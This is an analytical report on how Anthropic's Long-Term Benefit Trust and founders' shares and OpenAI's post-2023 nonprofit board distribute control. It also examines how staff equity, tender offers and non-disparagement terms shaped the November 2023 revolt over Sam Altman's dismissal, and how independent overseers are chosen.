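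Counting votes also leaves out who nominates the candidates. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a controlled company and need not have an independent nominating and governance committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power as overseer has thus allowed an insider onto the committee that deals with board appointments. One seat does not give her control, and Financial Express notes that the audit and pay committees have only independent directors, but a map of the company should include her seat.

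### Anthropic's reasons for the design

Anthropic wanted a board that could hold back a profitable product. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, its general counsel, Brian Israel, said that a company gains a clear advantage from having the best model on the market early, but that its safety researchers become more confident in a model the longer they can test it. Public benefit status makes it harder for shareholders to sue a board that chooses the extra testing. But Israel called that status "a flexibility, not a mandate", and it doesn't determine who sits on the board. The trust was meant to do that. The founders wrote an early version of it, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into their first investment documents in 2021.

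During the weekend of OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he said it could not. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's checks and balances made such an event much harder. At OpenAI, a few nonprofit directors who answered to no stockholder could dismiss the chief executive, whereas Anthropic's trust could still elect only one director and stockholders elected the rest. The reassurance to investors therefore depended partly on the trust's power still being limited.

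The founders' share came later, with the listing, and Anthropic defended it on different grounds. The prospectus describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and gives examples of restraint. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and has not built image or video generators, so that it could direct computing power to research and safety. These decisions lost the company some business. But the founders made them before they had the Class F share, when investors had more say, so the decisions are better evidence of the founders' intentions than of a need for 50.1% of the votes.

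Protection against a buyer is a stronger reason. Anthropic has long worried that authoritarians could gain control of powerful AI, and anyone who can afford enough shares can take over a company whose voting shares are widely held. The prospectus says that the new structure could make it more difficult to pursue an unwanted merger or takeover offer, or to remove directors through a shareholder vote. It also acknowledges that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

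### Who can overrule or end the trust

An overseer whose powers others can cancel is only as independent as they allow. In 2023, Anthropic did not say how large a majority of stockholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody could judge the trust without knowing that number. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough votes to reach the threshold. Trustees who knew this might never do anything stockholders disliked, even if the stockholders never used their power.

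*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), a follow-up by the same writer, gives the thresholds from the company's charter, which the writer obtained from the State of Delaware. Stockholders could approve a change to the trust's position in two ways, and both became harder in November 2025.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Each group votes separately | A majority of the founders' voting stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
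| All general votes counted together | 75% | 85% |

Anthropic's first outside investors bought Series A stock in 2021. Stockholders had two routes to changing the charter, and the trust's own votes did not count on either. Both routes also required the agreement of 75% of the directors, which meant four on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to vote for any change that weakened the trust.

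These numbers are a partial answer to the essay's criticism. After November 2024 the charter protected the trust quite well, provided that the trustees filled their seats with people who would stand by it. The founders also already had a strong position, because investors could not use the first route without them. If the founders' holdings were as equal then as they were in 2026, six of the seven had to agree after November 2025, since five would have held only 71% of the founders' stock. That would have let any two founders block this route. Investors could act against the founders' wishes only by gathering 85% of all general votes.

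The charter gave the Class T share its powers, but a separate trust agreement governed what the trustees could do, and in 2024 Anthropic had not published that agreement. Morley and colleagues had written that the same amendment processes applied to both documents, and that stockholders could use one of those processes without the trustees. The charter's extra requirement of a board vote does not fit easily with this description. The critic suspected that most of the stockholders' power over the trust lay in the unpublished agreement.

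The critic had also worried that the clause letting the company and some stockholders "enforce" the trust might let them direct it. The critic later added that an independent person had explained the clause as a normal feature of Delaware law, relevant only if the trustees break the trust's rules. The critic had not verified this. After looking further into who held which shares, the critic also tentatively came to think the charter's thresholds were reasonable, but still asked for the trust agreement to be published.

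Some scholars thought the investors' power over the trust was its best feature. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino 2026) reported on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about what can happen when nobody can easily restrain a company's guardians. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts followed, several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel, which they had tried to prevent.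 It later spun off its ice cream businesses.

Fried sees a similar outcome at OpenAI after its directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. He notes that Altman is back in office, the safety-minded directors are gone and safety seems to have suffered, though he does not say the directors did the wrong thing. Anthropic's version seemed better to him because a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. He reasoned that this threat would lead trustees to push the company in their direction but stop before going too far. The essay on the powerless trust warned about the same effect, and the two sides differ only on whether it is welcome. Fried's view has some force, since the guardians in both his cases achieved the opposite of what they wanted. But two cases are very few, and in both the guardians lost because others had more power than the documents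 suggested. A formal override would have made their defeat quicker and perhaps less damaging, but their original objections would have been just as valid.

The listing appears to have changed who can overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can do so together. The employees presumably vote through the Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. How easily the trust can be overruled depends on how much of the employee vote the founders need. If a bare majority of Class E is enough, a popular chief executive could probably obtain it in a few days. If the charter requires 85%, a modest minority of staff could block the override. Press accounts of the prospectus do not give this threshold, and the percentages from 2024 cannot be used instead because the share classes have changed since then. Anyone relying on the trust should check the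 current charter for the threshold and for any board vote that is also required.

If Mowshowitz is right, the change resolves the older criticism but creates a new problem. The trust was designed to withstand pressure from investors, who can no longer end it on their own. Amazon and Google, the two holders that the early essay presented as the greatest threat, have received shares without general voting rights. But the trust's directors also supervise the chief executive, and he and his colleagues can now help decide whether the trust survives. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had to threaten to leave for Microsoft before their chief executive was reinstated. A similar alliance between Anthropic's employees and chief executive might be able to prevail through a vote instead.

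Anthropic can answer that Class E gives most votes to employees who have pledged the most shares to charity, and who may therefore care more about the mission than the share price. This is a sensible way to choose voters, and should make them harder to win over with money. It helps less when staff sincerely trust their chief executive and the trustees do not, because generous employees can be as loyal as any others. The trustees would then need support from outside the company, where shareholders no longer have a decisive say.

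The 2024 charter had a better model for an emergency override. Its first route required separate approval from the founders, the early investors and the later investors, so neither management nor outside investors could end the trust alone. A listed company could copy this by requiring a majority of the Class A shares that insiders do not own, in addition to the votes of founders and staff. The override would still limit the trustees' power, as Fried wants, but the people they supervise could not use it alone.

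Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share to disappear or pass to someone not bound by the mission. The Standard reports that Anthropic's directors would then still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But few people can enforce such a duty in Delaware, and the body that could replace directors for neglecting it would be gone.

### How the count changes when people leave

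A count made on the day of the listing goes out of date as people leave. A founder can stop being a member of Founder LLC by quitting the company, dying, selling too many shares or giving "cause" for removal. With six founders left, a majority still takes four, and three can produce a tie. With five or four left, three people direct the 50.1%, and with three left, two people do. The special share begins to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, so the group that decides every general vote could shrink to two people while the share kept its full weight.

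The map needs a separate entry for who decides whether there is "cause" to remove a founder. If the founders judge one another, a majority could in principle strengthen its position by removing a dissenter. If the board or the trust decides, outsiders can influence the founders in a way that a count of share votes would not show.

The number of trustees can also fall. Two of the first five, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had left by April 2024, and neither had been replaced some months later, according to the critic who had obtained the charter. If a majority of the serving trustees is enough to act, two people could have exercised the trust's powers during that time. This mattered little while the trust was still acquiring its board seats, but under that rule, the same two vacancies today would let two people choose four of Anthropic's seven directors.

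## Examining what managers and staff gain from the change

OpenAI's employees had no vote on who should run the company in November 2023, yet within five days they had overturned the board's decision. Voting rights alone would not have predicted that. People with a great deal to lose can resist without a vote, so anyone who designs or judges a transition also needs a record of what managers and staff would gain or lose under each outcome.

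### What to collect

- Equity by rank. Find out how many shares, options or profit units the directors, executives, researchers and other staff hold. A company-wide average can hide a few people with hundreds of millions at stake and many recent hires with almost nothing.
- Vesting dates. Equity *vests* when its holder has earned the right to keep it, usually in stages over several years. If a large batch vests soon after the planned closing date, its holders have a reason to oppose any delay or upheaval.
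- Pending tender offers. A *tender offer* is an organised purchase of shares that lets employees of a private company turn equity into cash. Note the price, the closing date, how much each person may sell, and what would allow the buyer to withdraw.
- Forfeiture terms. Look for any clause that lets the company cancel or buy back vested equity, or shut a holder out of future sales, and find out who decides.
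- Promises that depend on the closing. These include bonuses, new share grants and posts at the new company. Funding can have the same effect. In spring 2025, OpenAI reportedly stood to lose half of a $40 billion funding round if it did not restructure by the end of the year, so everyone whose pay or shares depended on that money had a reason to hurry.

These figures are useful when read alongside the map of votes. If the members of a deciding group would each lose millions by refusing, their agreement is weak evidence that the plan is good. The same applies to people who have no vote but whom the company cannot run without.

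### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In a statement that OpenAI (2023) posted the same day, they said they had removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and expected Brockman to stay on under her. He resigned instead, and three senior researchers followed him, according to the podcast *Artificial* (2024).

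OpenAI's independent directors held no equity, a rule meant to keep them focused on the mission, but employees held shares and were about to sell some. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the offer was due to end in early December and that the investors had not yet wired the money. Two days after the dismissal, Business Today (2023) relayed reports that the sale was in doubt.

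On Sunday, Altman came back to the office for talks. The directors turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, then promised to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else from OpenAI who wanted to join them.

In a letter circulated on Monday, OpenAI staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They said they were "unable to work for or with people that lack competence, judgment and care" (Vance, Ludlow and Savov, *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*), and that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone, according to Gulf News. Early reports counted 500 to 600 signatures, but by the end of the day 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The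 signers included Murati and even Sutskever, who had publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. The revolt may not have been entirely the staff's own idea, since investors were looking into legal action against the board and Fortune's reporter understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the petition.

On the night of 21 to 22 November, Altman announced that he was coming back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. The departing directors won two concessions for their resistance, as Altman did not immediately regain his board seat and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee". The three researchers who had resigned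 also came back, so nobody had to carry out the threat.

### Why staff took the chief executive's side

The pending sale is the most obvious explanation. Fortune judged it "as good as dead" without Altman, and the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was pressing ahead with the sale, assuming it could get him back. Business Insider later interviewed current and former employees. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) quotes one who did not think Altman was the best chief executive but said that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff". Many staff thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic, and people close to them said they would rather have gone to another start-up. These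 accounts come from a few anonymous people and don't show how the 747 signers weighed their reasons.

Loyalty mattered as well. Keach Hagey, a reporter who appears in *Artificial*, mentions the share sale but first describes Altman as an inspiring leader whose staff believed they were building one of the most important products in the history of technology. *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* (Carter, 2023) reported that some signers held visas that depended on their jobs. This suggests devotion, since people seldom risk their right to stay in a country for a small financial gain, though the risk was probably smaller than it sounded because Microsoft had promised everyone a job by then.

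Sutskever's signature is harder to explain by money or loyalty alone. He had written the board a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, and he had voted for the dismissal. Fortune (2026) reported that he testified in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Staff had also been pressing him all weekend. Toner described the same fear among employees in an interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said staff heard that either Altman came back at once with a board of his own choosing or the company was finished. Some were thinking of the tender offer, and others of their teams or their work. She pointed out that neither outcome happened. Each new signature also added to the fear, because it made mass resignation,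 the most likely cause of a collapse, more plausible.

Toner said that employees also backed Altman because they were afraid of him. According to her, some had seen him retaliate against critics and did not dare to object once colleagues began calling for his return. Wccftech, citing Business Insider, also reports that some employees felt pressure to sign. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, so she has a reason to play down his support. Taylor, the new chair, replied that more than 95% of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman back. That figure does not rule out Toner's explanation, because employees who were afraid not to sign would have signed too.

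The board made all of this worse by explaining so little. It had accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave staff no examples. Popular Science's *Actually, never mind, Sam Altman is back as OpenAI's CEO* quotes a message in which an executive then told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial or safety practices. Altman testified that the directors had given him hardly any justification either, according to Quartz (2026). Meanwhile, the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", McCauley testified, according to Piedmont Exedra's report from the trial. Toner defends the secrecy by arguing that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had known what was coming. That is a good reason to keep quiet before the vote, but it does not explain the board's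 silence over the following three days, although legal caution may have played a part.

Fear that the company would collapse was probably the main reason people signed. It moved even a director who had voted for the dismissal, and it gave people with quite different concerns the same reason to sign. Because of the tender offer, staff also knew how much money they stood to lose and when. The directors could have done little about Altman's popularity, but they chose when to dismiss him and how to explain it. Waiting a few weeks for the sale to close would have removed part of the staff's motive, but Altman might have learned of the plan and acted first.

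### What a pending sale is worth to one employee

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of a sale. An engineer holds shares worth $3 million at the price of a pending tender offer, which would let her sell $1 million worth. If the dismissed chief executive returns, she expects the sale to close and her remaining shares to keep their value. If the board prevails, she thinks the sale has a 20% chance of closing, and she expects any shares she still holds, including those she could not sell, to lose half their value.

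| Invented example | Sale still pending | Sale completed |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive returns | $1.0m from the sale + $2.0m in shares = $3.0m | $1.0m in cash + $2.0m in shares = $3.0m |
| Board prevails | $0.2m expected from the sale + $0.4m expected in unsold shares + $1.0m in other shares = $1.6m | $1.0m in cash + $1.0m in shares = $2.0m |
| What his return is worth to her | $1.4m | $1.0m |

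If his return would secure both the sale and the share price, as in the example, her stake in his return is generally (1 − v) × (T(1 − p) + R). T is the value of the shares she may sell, and R is the value of the rest. If the board prevails, p is the chance that the sale still closes, and v is the fraction of their value that unsold shares keep. Once the sale is complete, the term with T drops out and her stake is (1 − v) × R. The same is true if the buyer must go ahead whoever is in charge, because p is then 1.

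Suppose she privately thinks the board was right. If she alone decided the outcome, backing the board would cost her an expected $1.4 million before the sale and $1 million after it. But hers is one signature among hundreds. If it raises the chance of his return by 0.1 percentage points, signing is worth only $1,400 to her before the sale and $1,000 after it. A moderate fear of standing out could easily outweigh that. If she thinks he has a 70% chance of returning, and that people who didn't sign would then lose $50,000 in pay and promotion, not signing would cost her an expected $35,000. So money can explain what the staff wanted as a group, but pressure from colleagues and managers may better explain why almost everyone signed.

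The same calculation can include Microsoft's offer. If the board prevails and the engineer stays, she expects $1.6 million. If everyone leaves, her old shares become worthless, but Microsoft would give her $3 million if it kept a promise to match them. Leaving is then the better choice if she thinks Microsoft is more than about 53% likely to keep the promise. Microsoft had agreed verbally to match OpenAI's pay, and some employees doubted that it would, according to a summary of the Business Insider interviews on the aggregator Best of AI. Only the employees with strong doubts were bluffing about leaving, and the board had no way to count them. The directors were prepared to test whether staff would quit, the Irish Times reported on Tuesday 21 November, but they gave way before finding out.

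A company that wants its board to be able to dismiss the chief executive can reduce these stakes in advance. It can hold share sales on regular dates under fixed rules and ask buyers to commit to the purchase regardless of who is in charge, though some buyers will want a lower price in return. Anthropic's 2025 buyback avoided part of OpenAI's problem because Anthropic itself was the buyer, so no outside investor could withdraw over a change of leader. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that current and former employees with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion. The 20% limit still left at least four-fifths of everyone's stake exposed to later events.

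A share listing goes further, because employees can sell on the exchange once any temporary ban on selling has ended. They no longer depend on a purchase that somebody has to organise and can call off. They will still care about the price of the shares they keep, and if the board dismisses a popular chief executive, they will see within minutes how much it has cost them.

### Equity as the price of silence

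Equity can also keep people quiet after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which most people would regard as earned pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

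When the terms became public, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Transformer noted reports that executives had known about highly restrictive exit documents. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released people who had already agreed to it, unless the ban bound both sides.

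OpenAI may well never have used the clause, but such a clause is most effective when the threat alone keeps people quiet. The engineer in the example would have had to risk $3 million to give one frank interview. The power to choose who may sell shares in the next sale gives a company much the same effect, since private-company shares are of little use to someone who cannot sell them. Anyone checking a transition should therefore read the share-sale rules as well as the exit papers, and check whether former employees can sell on the same terms as current ones.

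Former employees are useful to an overseer because they know how management behaves and no longer work for it. Whistleblower law protects some reports to the authorities, but much of what a director would want to hear about is legal conduct. OpenAI's terms for departing staff were already in use in November 2023. Staff deciding that weekend whether to believe the board could expect little public help from former colleagues, including any who might have agreed with the board.

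In April 2025, less than a year after OpenAI lifted the ban, twelve former employees spoke out in an *amicus brief*, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. They filed it in Musk's lawsuit, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. OpenAI was then still planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The twelve argued that this control was fundamental to the mission and had helped to recruit people who were told they would be building AI for humanity rather than for shareholders. One of them, Todor Markov, said in a separate declaration that he had left after losing trust in the leadership. He had come to see OpenAI's charter as "a smokescreen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent" that put no real check on the company.

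The twelve people were a small, self-selected group supporting a plaintiff who owned a competitor. Gioino records that a jury ruled against Musk in May 2026, although the verdict did not depend on how Markov felt about the charter. Their point about recruitment is still plausible. Emails from the same lawsuit suggest that OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit partly to attract researchers. If so, the promise of nonprofit control was part of what staff received for their work, and a list of gains and losses should include it, since a transition can make employees much richer and still take away something they joined for.

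### Staff as a check on management

Employees who joined for the mission may also defend it, which is the best argument for giving staff influence. They also see problems long before directors do. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman publicly accepted there was more to do, according to TIME, but Leike had joined Anthropic by the end of the month. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI at the end of 2024, when it was dissolving the team that studied the risks of highly capable AI, and she told the jury in Musk's case why she had left. Staff who stay can also act together, as they did in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which was about the speed of AI development rather than the fate of one executive.

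Resignations signal to outsiders that something may be wrong, but they also remove the people most willing to say so from the company. After several such departures, the remaining staff are likely to be more comfortable with management than before, and fewer may sign the next letter. Fried counts the later loss of safety-minded researchers among the harms of the 2023 dismissal. Campbell was also troubled that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. The 2023 staff letter had helped bring about that change in the board, whatever its signers intended.

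The revolt shows that employees can overrule a board. It is much weaker evidence that they would overrule a chief executive, because in 2023 employees' financial interests, loyalty and fear all favoured keeping him. A better test would be a dispute in which staff had to give up a share sale to stop something they thought dangerous. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign shows that some individuals will accept such a loss, but one case doesn't show that most staff would.

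Charitable pledges might make staff more willing to listen to the board. If the invented engineer had pledged 80% of her shares to charity, her personal stake in the chief executive's return would fall from $1.4 million to $280,000, and she would have much less reason to fear for her own future. But the charities would stand to lose the other $1.12 million. If she chose them carefully, perhaps because she thinks that each $5,000 will save a life, she could feel that loss more keenly than her own. Pledges therefore weaken the wish to be rich more than the wish for a high share price. This matters at Anthropic, where pledges largely determine how many Class E votes an employee has. Someone checking the arrangement should ask whether the pledges are binding and whether the charities have already received and sold the shares. Once a charity has sold them, the donor no longer has a reason to worry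 about the company's fortunes on its behalf.

### If AI does more of the research

Employees have all of this influence because the company needs them. Without its staff in 2023, OpenAI would have had little more than models that nobody could improve. If AI systems come to do much of the research, a mass resignation will do less damage, and management will have less reason to give in to the threat of one.

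The change may not be steady. As long as AI systems need skilled people to set their tasks and judge the results, those people become more important and everyone else becomes less so. Imagine, again with invented numbers, that a company once needed 700 researchers and now needs 30 to direct its systems. Any 10 of the 30 might be able to halt the work, which would once have required hundreds of people to act together. A small group of principled researchers could then be a powerful check, but they would also be much easier to win over. A billion dollars in new shares comes to about $1.4 million each for 700 people and $33 million each for 30. Management also chooses who stays among the 30, and can find 30 loyal people far more easily than 700. If the systems later need no direction, even this group loses its leverage.

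Automating a company's work could help its board remove a chief executive, because a staff revolt could no longer ruin the company and force the board to keep him. A board in the position of OpenAI's in 2023 could then dismiss him and continue the research, but only if it can take control of the systems and the computers they run on, and if somebody who knows how to operate them will follow its instructions. Otherwise the chief executive keeps the automated workforce and no longer needs the approval of the board or his employees.

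Many staff can still cause serious trouble by leaving, and management knows it. During a transition, staff could use that leverage to ask for protections that will last after the leverage is gone, such as equal access to share sales for employees who criticize the company, or a formal route to directors whom management did not choose. A promise that the company will always listen to its researchers is worth much less, because it lasts only as long as the company needs them.

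## Choosing overseers whom management did not pick

Giving staff a way to reach independent directors achieves little if the chief executive can draw up the list of candidates for those seats. Any charter that creates a board or trust to check management has to settle who proposes members, who approves them, how long they serve, what they may own and who picks their successors. Management could gain influence over the overseers through any of these choices.

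| Choice | Common answer | How management can capture it | Partial defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | A committee of the board | Executives join the committee or recommend people they know | Bodies outside the company propose some candidates |
| Approval | The existing members | They approve people who think as they do | Someone without a seat, such as a public official, must also agree |
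| Term | A few years, renewable | Members who want another term avoid quarrels with whoever grants it | One long term that nobody can renew |
| Financial interest | No shares in the company | Fees, later jobs, or gifts to a member's own organisation | Published interests and a waiting period before any paid work |
| Succession | Members choose their successors | A friendly majority fills every vacancy | Outsiders fill some of the seats |

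The rule for filling vacancies probably matters most in the long run. If a five-member board chooses its own new members by majority vote, three members friendly to management can fill every vacancy, and management's friends will hold all five seats once the other two members retire. Under the same rule, three members determined to keep management's friends out could do so for decades. The first appointments, which insiders usually make, therefore matter more than any later ones.

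Short terms make it easier to replace a bad overseer, but they give power to whoever decides on renewals. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, according to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. If the serving trustees also decide who stays, they could drop a lone dissenter within a year without having to give a reason. Long, staggered terms make overseers harder to replace. Anthropic's board will split into three groups with three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone, according to a Reuters report on the company's filing carried by KSL. Neither a hostile bidder nor shareholders with a good reason to want a new board could then replace more than about a third of the directors in any one year.

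A ban on owning shares can also leave directors with a reason to protect profits. OpenAI's Foundation holds 26% of the Group and a right to more shares if the company's value reaches a set level, and its directors decide which causes receive the money. A decision that cuts the Group's value by $100 billion would therefore cost the Foundation $26 billion that its directors could have given away. Fried and Reiter expect this to make the directors, even those who own no shares, somewhat less willing to sacrifice profit. Anthropic's trustees do not have this motive, because their special share carries no claim on profits.

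### OpenAI's board after 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit directors choose their own successors. By December 2025 the board had eight members, six of whom had joined since the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Those six included Bret Taylor, the chair; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other two were Adam D'Angelo, who had served on the old board, and Altman, who regained his seat in March 2024.

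Fried and Reiter presume that whoever picked the new directors expected them to behave differently from the old ones. This may not mean the new directors are timid, since anyone rebuilding the board had reason to want people who would explain a dismissal better. But only directors can vote on who joins the board next, and the chief executive they supervise is now one of them.

In 2025, the Foundation's eight directors appointed seven of themselves, all but Kolter, as the Group's entire board. If the Foundation decided by simple majority, dismissing a Group director took five votes. Even with Kolter's vote, the other four had to come from people who sat on the Group's board.

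Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Fried and Reiter suggest that if the boards were fully separate, Group directors might feel more distant from the Foundation's mission and give it less weight. A compromise would let some directors serve on both boards but reserve most of the Foundation's seats for people who serve only there.

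The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, stay off the Group's board. Kolter chairs that committee. They also required a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. But the Group's board itself decides whether a director has such a relationship or interest, and even honest directors may find it awkward to rule that a colleague of several years is too close to the chief executive.

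Outside investors who together hold two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the Group's directors in any twelve months. After the restructuring, Microsoft owned 27% of the company, or more than 36% of the shares the Foundation does not hold. If votes follow ownership, the other investors cannot remove anyone without Microsoft's support. The Foundation can also immediately fill any empty seat with a person of its choice, so Fried and Reiter think this removal power is weak.

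In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors from finance: David Vélez, the founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the Bank of New York Mellon, who became chair of the audit committee. Asianet Newsable linked both appointments to a possible share listing. The choices make sense for a company that may soon sell shares to the public, since it needs someone who can check its accounts, but they add little to the board's ability to judge a dangerous model. If both joined only the Group's board and nobody left, seven of its nine directors also sat on the Foundation's board.

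By contrast, Paul Christiano, appointed in September 2026, is an *alignment* researcher, meaning he studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reported that he joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee, and attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment partly addresses former employee Rosie Campbell's concern that the directors appointed after 2023 lacked safety experience.

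Few people would call Christiano management's candidate. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

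His career also shows how few people are both qualified for such a post and free of ties. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback. He then became one of Anthropic's first trustees, and later joined the American government's institute for testing AI models. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA* reports that he will keep advising the government but will stay out of model evaluations and matters concerning OpenAI. That protects the government's work from a conflict of interest, but it also means losing his help on the subjects he knows best. A rule excluding all former employees and former advisers to rivals would have excluded him, and perhaps most of the people who could follow a technical argument about whether a model is safe.

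With Christiano on the board, and if nothing else had changed, the Foundation had nine directors and still needed five votes to dismiss someone from the Group's board. Two of those votes could now come from directors without a vote on the Group's board, but the other three would have to come from directors who had one. Appointing two more directors without a Group vote would bring the Foundation's board to eleven, with four such directors and six votes needed for a dismissal. Appointing another four would give them a majority.

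### Anthropic's trustees and directors

Anthropic chose the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, and its founders took part in the choice. Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, knew AI or national security. The other three led charitable organisations: Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. None had a financial stake in the company. But all five had accepted an invitation from the people whose board they would help choose, and insiders rarely invite someone they expect to cause them trouble.

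If the founders had not appointed the first trustees, an outsider would have had to, and it is hard to name one that Anthropic could have trusted in 2023 with a young company's future. The founders' role is easier to defend as a way of starting the trust than as a lasting arrangement. By January 2026, Shah was the only one of the first five trustees still serving. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead a California working group on advanced AI models, according to Anthropic. Two of the trust's five seats were empty.

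Serving trustees pick new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of Fontaine's appointment. Fried and Reiter specify that this means consulting the company's directors and its chief executive. Although consultation is not a veto, it lets Dario Amodei object to a candidate before the name is public, and trustees who depend on his cooperation may prefer somebody he likes. Anthropic could easily reduce this worry by publishing, with each appointment, who suggested the person and whether management had favoured someone else.

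The trust was slow to use its main power. Its right to choose a majority of the directors took effect once Anthropic had raised $6 billion, which happened quickly. But its appointees became a majority only when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, according to Anthropic. He was a director by April 2026, two months after the company raised $30 billion in a single round. Careful searching may explain some of the delay, but leaving seats empty has the same effect as having no right to fill them.

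The trustees' choice of directors also matters. Fried and Reiter list the trust's four directors in April 2026 as Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the software executive Jay Kreps and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. If the list is right, the trust had placed three outsiders on a board of seven, and its majority depended on a founder's vote. According to press accounts of the November prospectus, she holds one of the seats that shareholders elect. That would solve the problem if the trustees gave their fourth seat to an outsider.

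Under the spring 2026 charter, four votes on the seven-member board were not enough to decide everything. Certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement with investors could require the consent of one investor-elected director or of at least 61% of the board. Four directors are only 57% of the board, so on those matters the trust's appointees would have needed a fifth vote or that one director's agreement.

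A nominating committee commonly proposes directors and recommends their committee assignments. Daniela Amodei can sit on Anthropic's because the company is using its exemption as a controlled company. The trust does not need the committee's approval for its four directors, so the immediate effect may be small. But an insider can now influence how the board uses those directors, including who joins the safety and risk committee. According to KSL, that committee's members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

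A founder could advise the committee on what the company needs from a director without having a vote on it, even if, as Anthropic can fairly argue, she knows those needs better than a newcomer does. The exemption is optional, and the board could give it up without changing the founders' shares or the trust.

### What overseers are able to find out

Independent members still get most of their information from the people they supervise. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they complained that his lack of candour was hindering the board's work. For example, the board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite.

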